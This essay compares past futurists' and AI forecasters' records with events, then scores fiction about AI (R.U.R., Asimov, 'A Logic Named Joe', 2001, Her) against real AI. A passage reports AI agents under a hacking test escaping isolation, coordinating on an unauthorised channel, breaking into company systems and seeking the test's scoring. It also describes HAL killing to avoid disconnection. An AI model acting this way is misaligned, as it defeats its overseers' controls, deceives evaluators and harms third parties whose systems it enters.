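Most of the predictions had no date, so the scorers usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke wrote that surgeons would certainly operate one day on patients a world away. In their spreadsheet, the scorers gave this a deadline of 1997 and marked it wrong because remote surgery is rare. They gave the same deadline to a passage on machines that assemble solid objects and marked it right as a prediction of 3D printing, although Clarke wrote only that we "may one day" have them.

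A prediction's real deadline can also determine whether it is scored as right or wrong. Clarke reported in his 1986 book that engineers were working on computers that program computers, and warned that thousands of programmers would have to retrain. Arb marked this wrong for 2019. Computers have since become good at programming, so a scorer who allowed a few extra years might mark it right. Clarke also expected AI to be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities" by 2019, which the scorers called "not right but not totally wrong".

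Heinlein's readers have disagreed about his record for decades. In 1997, Justin Rye judged his predictions for 2000 laughably inaccurate, while John C. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions*, judged the same list bold and mostly accurate. One prediction was that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb's team first marked this right, citing autopilots and a military command aircraft. A reader objected that Heinlein meant central control of every plane, and the team changed the mark to ambiguous, though the reader still thought the prediction was wrong.

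### Fine, or hopeless?

Karnofsky concludes that the record is fine. He considers Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's unserious, and thinks the three together did about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people who had not tried very hard. They gave no probabilities and little reasoning. Karnofsky thinks modern forecasts of AI deserve more trust because the forecasters survey experts, weigh counterarguments and practise estimating their own uncertainty. He argues that people should take these forecasts seriously even if they are only as reliable as Asimov's.

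The programmer Dan Luu judged futurists in general much more harshly. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid picking only good or bad ones, and scored their older predictions as written. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Luu could not score others because their predictions were too vague or too far ahead.

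Luu attributes the failures to a shallow understanding of the subject, a habit of applying one big idea to everything, and little interest in past mistakes. Dixon, for instance, saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right and, in Luu's view, knew his field far better. But Luu picked Yegge and the other good predictors from memory, which is a weaker basis for the comparison than the Wikipedia list.

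Part of the disagreement arises because the assessments scored different people. Luu also examined the Arb study and accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein remain well ahead of the futurists even when near misses count as misses. But Luu objects that many of their "right" answers were not predictions. Luu would exclude any claim that something "may well" happen, since no event could prove it false. One passage that the scorers marked right is a series of questions about whether computers would make sport too predictable. Luu would also mark some other successes as wrong on a strict reading.

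The two scorers also treat lists differently. Clarke wrote that the descendants of factory robots would work as undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters, nuclear inspectors, companions and astronauts. Arb entered these jobs as separate predictions, marking four right and the companions wrong. Luu treats a list joined by "and" as one claim, which is wrong if any part is wrong. Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would both be in wide use by 2019, and Luu marked this wrong, although neural networks were widely used. Under Luu's rule, Clarke's list would count as one wrong prediction.

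### The missing baseline

A hit rate is hard to judge without knowing what someone with no foresight would have scored. Karnofsky acknowledges that no clear benchmark exists and relies instead on how difficult the predictions look.

A crude benchmark for these writers is a sceptic who denies every prediction. Across all the predictions in Karnofsky's counts, not only the purely technological ones, Asimov was right 23 times and wrong 29 times, or 44 per cent right. The sceptic would have been right 56 per cent of the time against Asimov, 53 per cent against Clarke and 68 per cent against Heinlein. Few people would have learned much from the sceptic, because most specific claims about the future are false and denying them takes little knowledge. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 out of 23 public bets, mostly by taking the cautious side against people with dramatic opinions. Luu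 admires the record but points out that this method will never reveal a big change until it is nearly certain.

The difficulty ratings should correct for this, but the results are odd. If the ratings measured how unlikely a prediction was, the hardest predictions should have come true least often. Heinlein's did, but Clarke was right on 58 per cent of his hardest predictions and 45 per cent of the rest, and Asimov on 48 and 42 per cent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. They could also be due to hindsight, since the scorers knew what had happened, and a detailed prediction looks more remarkable once it has come true. The name of the top rating, "prescient", may have added to this bias, because people seldom use the word for predictions that turned out wrong.

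A fair test would compare each prediction with the probability that well-informed people gave it at the time. Almost nobody recorded such probabilities in the 1960s, so the raters had to guess them half a century later.

Karnofsky cites a 2002 study of *The Year 2000*, a celebrated book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which judged about 45 per cent of them accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, interpreted Kahn and Wiener as 90 to 95 per cent sure of their claims. At 90 per cent confidence, that record has an average squared error of 0.45. The same forecasts made with 45 per cent confidence would score 0.25, no better than saying 50 per cent every time. Karnofsky concludes that past forecasters were overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. The scores support the charge of overconfidence better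 than the second claim, which depends on how unlikely the predictions were.

### Kurzweil's many scores

Kurzweil made bold predictions with specific dates in several books, and his supporters often put his accuracy at 86 per cent. Peter Diamandis, who founded a university with him, got this figure by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Luu checked the Wikipedia list Diamandis had cited and found 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7 of 62 with some borderline cases included.

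Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong also scored Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, on a five-point scale from true to false. His predictions for 2009 came out true or weakly true about as often as false or weakly false. Those for 2019 came out false or weakly false almost three times as often as true or weakly true. Karnofsky took these results as evidence of a mediocre to fine record. Luu replies that the volunteers each chose which predictions to rate, so adding up their ratings does not give the share of predictions that came true. When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 came out as true.

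| Predictions | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 147 since the 1990s | Correct, or a year or two off | 86% |
| 62 from Wikipedia's list | Correct as written, borderline cases included | 11% |
| 59 from Wikipedia's list | Correct as written | 7% |
| 105 for 2019 | Share of all votes for "true" | 12% |
| 105 for 2019 | Average vote closest to "true" | 3% |

The 86 per cent figure is hard to defend, since the list supporting it contains so many failures. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly dull, such as continued economic growth without a global collapse, and the wide use of hearing implants that were already spreading when he wrote. The boldest predictions, such as life expectancy rising by more than a year every year by 2011, failed. If Kurzweil had foreseen even a few great changes, he would be worth listening to despite the low figures.

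Kurzweil may still have been more early than wrong. Karnofsky thinks Kurzweil will look prescient if AI transforms the world this century and badly mistaken if it doesn't.

### Scoring with a language model

Human scorers are slow as well as subjective. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (Jonny Spicer, 2025) tested whether language models could do part of the work. Spicer, who worked at the forecasting organisation Sage, gave OpenAI's models a newspaper article by Asimov and told them to extract its predictions about technology and score them from 0 to 2.

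GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, while the reasoning model o1 found 12 to 17. In one typical run, the model found 15 predictions where Arb's team had found 14, and 10 of them matched. The model and the team gave the same score to seven of those 10. Spicer puts the agreement above 60 per cent and expects that more examples in the prompt could raise it to about 90 per cent.

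Ten predictions from one article are too few to establish much. Spicer had also adjusted the prompt several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so the test partly measures how well the model can imitate Arb's scorers. Without independent human scores, there is no way to tell whether the model was wrong where its scores differed from Arb's. It generally scored more harshly than Arb, as Luu would have. A model may be most useful for scoring thousands of predictions by the same rules, then rescoring them under two or three rival sets to show how much the result depends on the rules.

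Models have improved greatly since then. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. One of the competing companies, Preseen, is also trying to score news pundits' records to determine which pundits its system should rely on.

### Recent forecasts of AI

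The Big Three mostly erred by expecting too much. Scientific American's review of Asimov's 1964 predictions concludes that almost every new technology arrives later than science fiction writers imagine. Forecasts of AI have often failed in the same way. In 1993, Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023.

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took between six and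 eighteen.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

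The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, for a squared error of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

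Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also failed to appreciate how test scores grow. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, so AI can score close to zero on a test shortly before mastering it.

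The date of the review makes underestimates easier to find. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but one that looked too high still had more than two months to come true. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. The timing can't explain errors as large as those on FrontierMath, but it does affect the overall count. All the forecasts also depended on the same trend, so a single surprise could make most of them wrong in the same direction.

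Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that some influential forecasts expected AI to progress faster on real work than it has. Naam uses internal OpenAI figures on the length of task that the company's AI completes 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October, this length grew much more slowly than the scenario *AI 2027* or an extrapolation from test results had implied. Naam's and Todd's views are largely compatible, because tests consist of tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check, and office work mostly doesn't.

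The careful long-range forecasts that Karnofsky hoped would improve on Asimov's are harder to judge. The best known is Biological Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then calculated when developers could afford it. Her estimate centred on the 2050s. Luu objected that the result depended heavily on how fast computer hardware would improve, which Cotra had no special expertise to estimate. Varying that rate moved the estimated chance of transformative AI by 2100 from 34 to 88 per cent.

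In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that more computation would drive progress, but thinks Cotra's date for advanced AI was about twenty years too late. Current estimates mostly run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Luu was therefore right to distrust the forecast's precision, but readers who dismissed it as science fiction would have trusted it too little. Nobody can score the forecast conclusively until advanced AI exists.

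## Fictional AI compared with the AI that was built

Forecasts of advanced AI can't be fully scored yet, but by late 2026 enough AI exists to check some of the best-known stories about thinking machines against it. A story is harder to score than a prediction in an essay because it seldom makes separate claims. It describes a whole machine, including its form, its owner and how it goes wrong, and some of these details may match reality while others don't.

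### Choosing the works

A well-read person could pick six stories that look prophetic, or six that look absurd. Luu's *Futurist predictions* guarded against this by using a ready-made list. A similar safeguard for fiction is to choose notable works about AI whose setting date has passed, plus a few early ones with no firm date. Six works that fit are Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), Isaac Asimov's robot stories (from 1940), Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Vernor Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) and the film *Her* (2013).

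The rule still leaves room for choice. It would also admit *Blade Runner* (1982), set in 2019, whose artificial humans would make fiction look less accurate. A fuller study could start from Wythoff and Leane's dataset, which includes Wikipedia editors' notes on whether stories "set in a future now past" came true. Some of the dates are also doubtful. *Her Predicted 2025 Spoilers* (Peliplat, 2025) reports that a search through parts of *Her* found no date on screen, although the film appears on lists of films set in 2025. If the year came from outside the film, the film deserves less credit for getting it right.

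### Six works on six points

The first row of the table describes real AI. Each work below it gets 1 for a close match, ½ for a partial match, and 0 for a mismatch or if there is nothing to compare.

| | Form and interface | Order of abilities | How it was made | Who controls it | How it fails | How the public took it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI in late 2026** | Chat by text or voice; software agents | Chess, then language, pictures and code; no general household robots yet | Training on vast amounts of text and images | A few companies | False answers, harmful advice, unauthorised actions | Mass use at home and work |
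| ***R.U.R.*** | 0: humanlike bodies | 0: manual work first | 0: artificial flesh from a secret recipe | ½: one company, until the revolt | 0: robots destroy humanity | ½: worldwide sales as cheap labour |
| **Asimov's robots** | 0: metal bodies | 0: movement before speech | 0: laws built into the brain | ½: one company, under tight restrictions | ½: rules conflict | 0: fear, and a ban on Earth |
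| **"A Logic Named Joe"** | 1: home screen and keyboard on a network | 1: looking up facts, then giving advice | 0: a factory accident | ½: one company, which nearly loses control | ½: harmful advice and leaked secrets, but no errors | 1: one in every home |
| ***2001*** | ½: conversation, but with one giant machine | 0: every ability by 2001 | ½: learning, but from a teacher | ½: officials whose orders the crew haven't seen | ½: conflicting orders, then murder | 0: astronauts only |
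| ***Rainbows End*** | 0: displays in contact lenses | 0: virtual scenery everywhere, no chatbots | 0: no explanation | 0: nobody knows | ½: a hired mind with its own plans | ½: everyone online, but not to talk to AI |
| ***Her*** | 1: a voice in the ear | 1: conversation before robots | ½: programmers' personalities, then experience | ½: a company that hardly appears | 0: the AIs leave | 1: friendship and love |

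The six works score 13 points out of 36. "A Logic Named Joe" and *Her* get 4 each, *2001* gets 2, and the rest get 1 each. These scores are rough, and another reader could change several of them by half a point. Even so, later works don't look reliably better than earlier ones, since a story from 1946 ties with a film from 2013 and scores well above a novel from 2006. The works score lowest on how the machine was made, with 1 point out of 6, and highest on how the public adopted it, with 3.

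### Experts on HAL

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001*, is the most closely studied of these machines. HAL talks, reads lips, plays chess, recognises a face in a sketch and assesses the crew's psychology. According to *Learning about the Future from 2001* (Wolfram, 2018), the details came from IBM, then by far the world's largest computer company. IBM advised the filmmakers and was already working on speech recognition, image recognition and computer chess. The resemblance between HAL and later computers therefore partly reflects how IBM's research plans turned out.

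The film also repeated IBM's mistaken assumptions about computers. HAL calls itself "incapable of error", which Wolfram compares to the company's marketing for its System/360 computers. Few people in 1968 understood that all large programs have bugs. Stork notes that HAL is as large as a school bus, while real computers became small. The astronauts have no laptops and take notes with pens on clipboards.

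David Stork, a specialist in pattern recognition, asked leading researchers to compare HAL with real computers for *HAL's Legacy* (1997), published in the year of HAL's birth in Arthur C. Clarke's novel. Stork concluded that computers had matched or passed HAL at narrowly defined tasks, such as chess, but fell far short in language and common sense. He suspected that describing an arbitrary scene, from a sunset over a fishing village to Grand Central Station at rush hour, would be one of the last abilities to arrive. Chatbots can now do this from a photograph. They learned it at about the same time as they learned to hold a conversation, and other abilities that people find easier, such as tidying a kitchen, are still missing.

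In the same month, Garfinkel (1997), in *2001 Double Take*, made separate forecasts for HAL's abilities. Speech recognition at HAL's level would come by 2001, natural-sounding speech in about five years, and real understanding of language in 10 to 30. The speech recognition forecast was too early, since Wolfram says that serious voice systems needed computing power that only became available in the late 2000s. The forecast for understanding covered 2007 to 2027, and the chatbots of the early 2020s arrived within that range if fluent conversation on almost any subject counts as understanding. The range was wide, but it could have proved wrong, and the film made no comparable forecast.

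Yee (1997), in a review of *HAL's Legacy*, attributes the mistakes about AI in *2001: A Space Odyssey* mostly to the field of AI. In the 1960s, AI researchers also thought that a machine like HAL was not far off. Clarke and the director, Stanley Kubrick, consulted the best experts available and could hardly have been more accurate without disagreeing with them.

### Learning from text

None of the six works describes a machine that becomes intelligent by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. Čapek's robots are made from a chemical recipe, and Joe results from a flaw too small for precision gauges to detect. Samantha, the AI in *Her*, comes a little closer, because she says her character draws on the personalities of millions of programmers and grows with experience.

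Experts writing in 1997 also failed to predict how AI would be built. In *HAL's Legacy*, Marvin Minsky called for a return to the general principles of learning and reasoning, Stephen Wolfram expected the answer to come from complex systems built from simple rules, and Ray Kurzweil proposed copying a scanned brain. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, a chapter republished as Dennett (2020), the philosopher Daniel Dennett favored Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT that was meant to have a childhood, playing with objects and making friends. Doug Lenat was entering common sense into a database by hand, in statements such as "Once you are dead, you stay dead." Lenat came closest, because he thought that a machine with enough of these statements could go on to learn by reading. In 1983 he had expected to reach that stage in ten years, and by 1997 he was hoping for 2001.

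*2001* was right to portray an AI that learned and was not simply programmed. HAL mentions a human teacher, and Clarke's novel describes an "electronic childhood" lasting a few weeks. But Wolfram argues that machine learning began to work because engineers gave up teaching at a human pace and fed their systems millions or billions of examples.

Chess had already shown that a machine could reach a human result by a very different method. In *HAL's Legacy*, Murray Campbell, one of the builders of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, analyses HAL's game against the astronaut Frank Poole. HAL plays as a person might, setting a trap that suits Poole's level of play and accepting a winning move without looking for the quickest checkmate. Deep Blue, which in 1996 became the first computer to beat the reigning world champion in a regulation game, searched huge numbers of positions and chose its moves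 as if its opponent would always find the best reply. In the 1960s most AI researchers expected chess computers to reason as HAL seems to.

Writers had little reason to expect that AI would be built from text. There were only a few thousand computers in 1968, and hardly any writing was in a form they could read. People regarded computers as calculators, and Wolfram recalls that "there didn't seem to be anything calculational about text". In 2018, Wolfram thought something close to HAL could be built, but he considered everyday conversation one of the less developed parts because its objective was unclear. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than five years later.

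### Conversation and pictures before robots

Čapek's play introduced the word "robot", and its robots are workers with bodies. The robot nursemaid in Asimov's "Robbie" can run, play and rescue a child but cannot speak. Real AI developed in roughly the opposite order. *AI Did Not Arrive the Way Science Fiction Imagined* (2026) observes that AI entered society through chat windows, search boxes and code editors, while general-purpose humanoid robots are still mostly confined to factories and laboratories.

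Garfinkel suggested in 1997 that the hardest abilities to program are those people use without knowing how they do it. This helps explain why robots are late, but by the same reasoning, language should have been late too. Language probably came sooner because people had written billions of pages that a machine could learn from, while nobody had made a comparable record of how hands fold laundry. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, makes the related point in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) that models trained mostly on text and images are poor at spatial reasoning.

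Robots also suit drama, since an actor can play one and an audience can see what it is doing. That may explain why so few writers imagined AI as a text box. Most writers also didn't foresee that AI would make art. HAL, for example, compliments an astronaut's drawing but doesn't draw. Of the machines in these works, only Samantha in *Her* composes music, and that film came out less than a decade before programs could produce songs and pictures on request.

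Fiction's depiction of AI as a general mind looks more accurate now than it did a few years ago. The same model can write software, discuss a photograph and prove theorems, so its range is closer to HAL's than to that of Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Hamilton, in *What Science Fiction Missed About AI*, complains that writers imagined general minds while engineers built narrow systems that excel at one task and fail at the next. That was a fair description of AI for decades, but it no longer fits current models. Their abilities are still uneven, however, and Bengio thinks there may never be a clear moment when machines reach human-level intelligence.

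### Asimov's Three Laws as a forecast

Asimov's laws rank human safety above obedience, and obedience above the robot's own survival. They amount to a prediction that manufacturers will be able to build machines that cannot break their built-in rules, but that these machines will still do things nobody intended.

"Runaround" (1942), set on Mercury in 2015, shows how this can happen. A man casually orders a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, without mentioning that his life depends on it. The pool is dangerous to approach, and Speedy's makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself because it was expensive. Speedy advances until the danger outweighs the weak order, retreats until the order prevails again, and ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two balance. One of the men breaks the deadlock by walking into danger himself, which triggers the law against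 letting people come to harm.

The first prediction has failed so far. Developers write down principles for their models, but they instil them by training, which produces tendencies rather than the unbreakable laws of Asimov's robots. After a small change to its training, the model that had learned the merchant shipping charter could still recite the rules but mostly ignored them.

The second prediction has held up much better. Wolfram argues that no finite set of precise instructions can rule out every unintended consequence for a system that does sophisticated computation, because often the only way to find out what such a system will do is to run it. Asimov didn't have this argument, and he needed the laws to go wrong to have a plot, so his success is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. But he did identify a real difficulty, that instructions that are sensible separately can combine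 badly, and he worked through examples in more detail than most engineers of the 1940s had reason to.

### A question-answering machine in every home

*A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946) describes a household machine called a logic, with a screen and a keyboard. Logics connect to "tanks", buildings full of recorded facts and broadcasts. People use logics for video calls, weather forecasts, share prices and their children's homework. Censor circuits block dangerous questions with the message "Public Policy Forbids This Service."

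Because of a manufacturing accident, one logic, nicknamed Joe, can alter how all the others work. Joe disables the censor circuits and offers to tell anyone how to do anything. A repairman asks, as a joke, how to get rid of his wife, and gets instructions for an undetectable poisoning. A fourteen-year-old boy learns to counterfeit money. Within a day there are 54 more robberies than usual. The machines also give useful answers, such as the solution to an electronics problem that a company had worked on for thirty years. Then they start revealing people's ages, arrests and bank accounts to anyone who types in a name. The narrator begs a technician to shut down the tank, but the technician replies that it does the computing for every business and that people have forgotten how to live without it.

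The University of Kentucky's lecture notes *A Logic Named Joe* list only the successful predictions in Leinster's story of the same name, including home computers, servers and questions in ordinary language. Leinster's most important error is that logics, the story's computers, "can't lie" and never make a mistake, whereas chatbots state falsehoods with confidence. He also has a single faulty machine cause the change from looking things up to asking for advice overnight. In reality, the change from the first web search engines to ChatGPT took more than two decades, and companies made it on purpose.

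### *Rainbows End* and *Her* reach their date

*Rainbows End* and *Her* are both supposed to take place in 2025, so critics have been able to compare them with the real year. In *Rainbows End*, people wear contact lenses and clothing that overlay digital images on everything they see. According to Metavert's *Rainbows End*, this technology has replaced the smartphone, the laptop and the television. Lemire (2015) checked the novel ten years early and thought its prediction that many people would earn small sums from odd jobs found online was almost certainly coming true. He also found its world of constant connection and no privacy plausible.

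*A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) counts both as successes, and lists augmented-reality goggles, driverless cars and a cure for Alzheimer's disease as failures. The verdict on driverless cars was a little early, because Waymo was selling rides in several American cities by 2025. The novel's larger omission is advanced AI. Its characters get help from other people online, and the only likely AI is Rabbit, a mysterious figure whom intelligence officers hire without knowing what it is. Yet the novel is set in 2025, within the period from 2005 to 2030 when Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive.

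*Her* comes much closer. Its hero, Theodore, buys an operating system that speaks through an earpiece, organises his life and becomes his girlfriend. According to The New York Times' *‘Her’ Was Set in 2025. What Did It Get Right About Love?*, people would have found the idea of loving an AI weird or sad when the film opened. A column from the newspaper group CNHI cites a report that as many as one in five Americans have had intimate exchanges with a chatbot. "Intimate" could cover many things, but the figure suggests that Theodore would not be unusual now.

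In a 2014 review of the film, Kurzweil predicted that its pin-sized cameras would exist by about 2020 and an AI like Samantha by 2029. Whether Samantha arrived early or late depends on which of her qualities are counted. People could hold fluent spoken conversations with an AI by 2024. But Samantha also has feelings and desires of her own, and Stone reports that experts overwhelmingly agree that today's systems are not sentient. Awards Radar's *Illusions of ‘Her’* (2025) criticizes admirers of the film for ignoring key elements that had not come true. *AI Did Not Arrive the Way Science Fiction Imagined* distinguishes human attachment to AI, which has arrived, from machine consciousness, for which there is no reliable evidence.

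The film also shows little of the business behind Samantha. Santa Clara University's *The Heart as Automaton* notes that her maker, Element Software, is curiously absent, and raises the question of who can see Theodore's data. Theodore loses Samantha because she and the other AIs outgrow humanity and leave, while users of the companion app Replika went through something like mourning because the company changed the app's features. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened inquiries into several makers of AI companions, out of concern about how they profit from users' attachment and protect children.

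PopMatters' *In Love with ‘Her’ Hallucination in Our Era of Rising AI* (2025) calls *Her* far more influential than predictive. Some evidence supports this. When OpenAI demonstrated a talking assistant in May 2024, its head, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her". If people at AI companies had the film in mind when they designed their products, those products match its AI closely in form and interface partly because the film influenced them.

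### Machines that pursue the wrong goal

Leinster's Joe only "wants to work right", and disables the censor circuits because they get in the way of answering questions. The narrator stresses that Joe is not like the robots in other stories, which decide to wipe out the human race. HAL, in Clarke's novel, has similar motives. Its orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew conflict with its commitment to truth, and it begins to make mistakes. When the astronauts plan to disconnect it, it kills to protect the mission.

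Something comparable happened at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledges that these actions were misaligned with the tasks it had set. The company and two outside organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). One of the outside reports, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came from METR, which evaluates AI models. It found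 that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

This is the strongest match between the six works and real events. As in "A Logic Named Joe", the machines showed no hatred of people and treated a safety barrier as an obstacle. But Joe is a unique accident, and the narrator saves civilisation by unplugging one machine. OpenAI's agents worked as a group, and software of this kind is easy to copy. Dennett foresaw the copying, writing that once engineers had built one HAL they could duplicate it by the thousand, like compact discs. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was much closer to their assigned task than murder was to HAL's.

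Before the incident, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang told Stone that people who fear AI turning on humanity are attributing to it the ruthless ambition of technology companies. The incident shows that real agents can pursue a goal nobody gave them at other people's expense, though it doesn't settle whether AI could threaten humanity. In the same article, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell suggests that the result for people might be the same even if misbehaving models are only acting out stories from their training data.

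### A theme without a date or a mechanism

Someone who left a cinema in 1968 believing that a computer would one day act against its operators' wishes was right, but the belief didn't include a date or a kind of machine. It would have been just as right if the first case had come in 1975 or 2150, or had involved a power station.

A story with the right theme but the wrong mechanism can also suggest the wrong precautions. A reader guided by *2001* would look for secret orders that conflict with a machine's other duties. A reader of Asimov would draft better laws, and a reader of Leinster would inspect the factory for tiny defects. These precautions would have done little to stop agents that tried to find out how a test was scored.

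Some stories make a more useful kind of claim, about what will follow if a certain machine exists. Leinster's story implies that if everybody can ask a machine anything, some people will ask how to commit crimes, the owners will need filters, and the filters will sometimes fail. This claim has no date and doesn't depend on how the machine works, but it could have proved false once such machines existed, and it proved true. Leinster could make it in 1946 because it is mostly about people, whom he could observe. *Her* succeeds for a similar reason, since lonely people were already becoming attached to things that seemed to respond to them.

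Fiction's claims about people can also be wrong. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, cheap artificial workers make human labour unnecessary. Studies cited in *AI Did Not Arrive the Way Science Fiction Imagined* find that AI has so far changed the tasks within jobs more than it has eliminated jobs, although Čapek's prediction may still come true. Critics who select such claims in hindsight also tend to favour the ones that came true. A fairer method would be to record what each story implies about a technology before the technology exists, as people could do now for machines that are still fictional. Leinster's story could have given a planner in 1946 good reason to prepare for users asking harmful questions, but no way to estimate when this would begin, even to within decades.

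## Why characters smarter than their authors are hard to write

Leinster had people to observe, but a writer portraying a mind far above the human level has no example to observe. Vernor Vinge ran into this problem at the start of his career. "Bookworm, Run!", the first story he sold in the United States, came out in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. Its hero is a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence, and Vinge thought the important story would be the sequel, about the first amplified human. He never wrote it, but he once tried something similar. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected that story in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

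In a passage that Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reproduces, Vinge tells this story and concludes that superhuman characters should stay offstage, or appear as children, as in Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as in Campbell's own "The Idealists". Vinge adds an option that Campbell never mentioned, a senile superman, which an episode of the television comedy *Quark* used. All of these spare the author from showing an adult superhuman mind at full strength. The chimpanzee was easier to write because an animal that grows more intelligent must first pass through the human range, which a human writer knows well.

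### The argument for Vinge's Law

Vinge's Law holds that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. The usual wording comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also writes fiction. The argument is that an author has to decide what a character says and does, but someone much more intelligent would notice things the author misses and choose plans the author would never think of. An author who could reliably work out those plans could use the same method in real life, and so would already be as intelligent as the character.

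Other authors can give the character a plan they thought of themselves, which makes the character no more intelligent than they are. Or they can invent a plan that sounds brilliant without knowing whether it would work, and then readers have only the narrator's word that the character is a genius.

This is a law only in a loose sense. Nobody has measured how much smarter a character must be to count as "significantly" smarter. The law also applies only to realistic characters, since any author can state that a character has an IQ of 1,000. The argument assumes that author and character face the same problem with the same time and information, which is rarely true.

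Authors can also borrow from experts. The chess game that HAL wins in *2001* comes from a real one played in Hamburg in 1910, so the filmmakers didn't have to be good at chess. But until recently, authors could borrow nothing better than the work of the best human experts.

### What an author can do within the law

An author's greatest advantage is time. Arbital credits the novelist Larry Niven with observing that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. If a novelist spends 60 eight-hour days, or 1,728,000 seconds, on a decision that a character makes in ten seconds, the character seems to think about 170,000 times as fast as the novelist.

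An author can also choose the answer first and then write a problem to fit it. In Arthur Conan Doyle's *A Study in Scarlet* (1887), Sherlock Holmes meets Dr Watson and infers at once from his tanned face, pale wrists and stiff arm that he has been in Afghanistan. Doyle could work backwards, because he had already decided where Watson had been and only needed signs that pointed there. A real detective would meet many tanned men with stiff arms who had never been to Afghanistan.

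Yudkowsky describes this as giving characters only the puzzles they can solve, and lists two similar devices. One is to put something useful in an early chapter for the character to find later. Vinge does this in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which a malign superintelligence called the Blight spreads across the galaxy. A ship carrying the means to defeat it escapes in the opening pages, long before the heroes learn what is aboard.

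The other device is to declare that a clever idea works. Many ideas that sound excellent fail in practice, but an author can write that this one succeeded. Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) ends with a duel between two men whom a medical treatment has made superhumanly intelligent. Reynolds destroys his rival, Leon, by speaking a single word. The word works because Reynolds has already exposed Leon to sights and sounds that are harmless separately but form a fatal pattern once he hears it. Chiang doesn't explain the pattern, and no reader could check whether one like it is possible. Readers believe the scene because Leon narrates it, and by then he seems intelligent enough for them to accept his account of his own defeat.

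According to Yudkowsky, these devices let a character show somewhat more intelligence than the author put in, but the author still has to put some in. He blames Hollywood's unconvincing geniuses on writers who try to portray genius without doing any thinking at all.

### Faster thought and better thought

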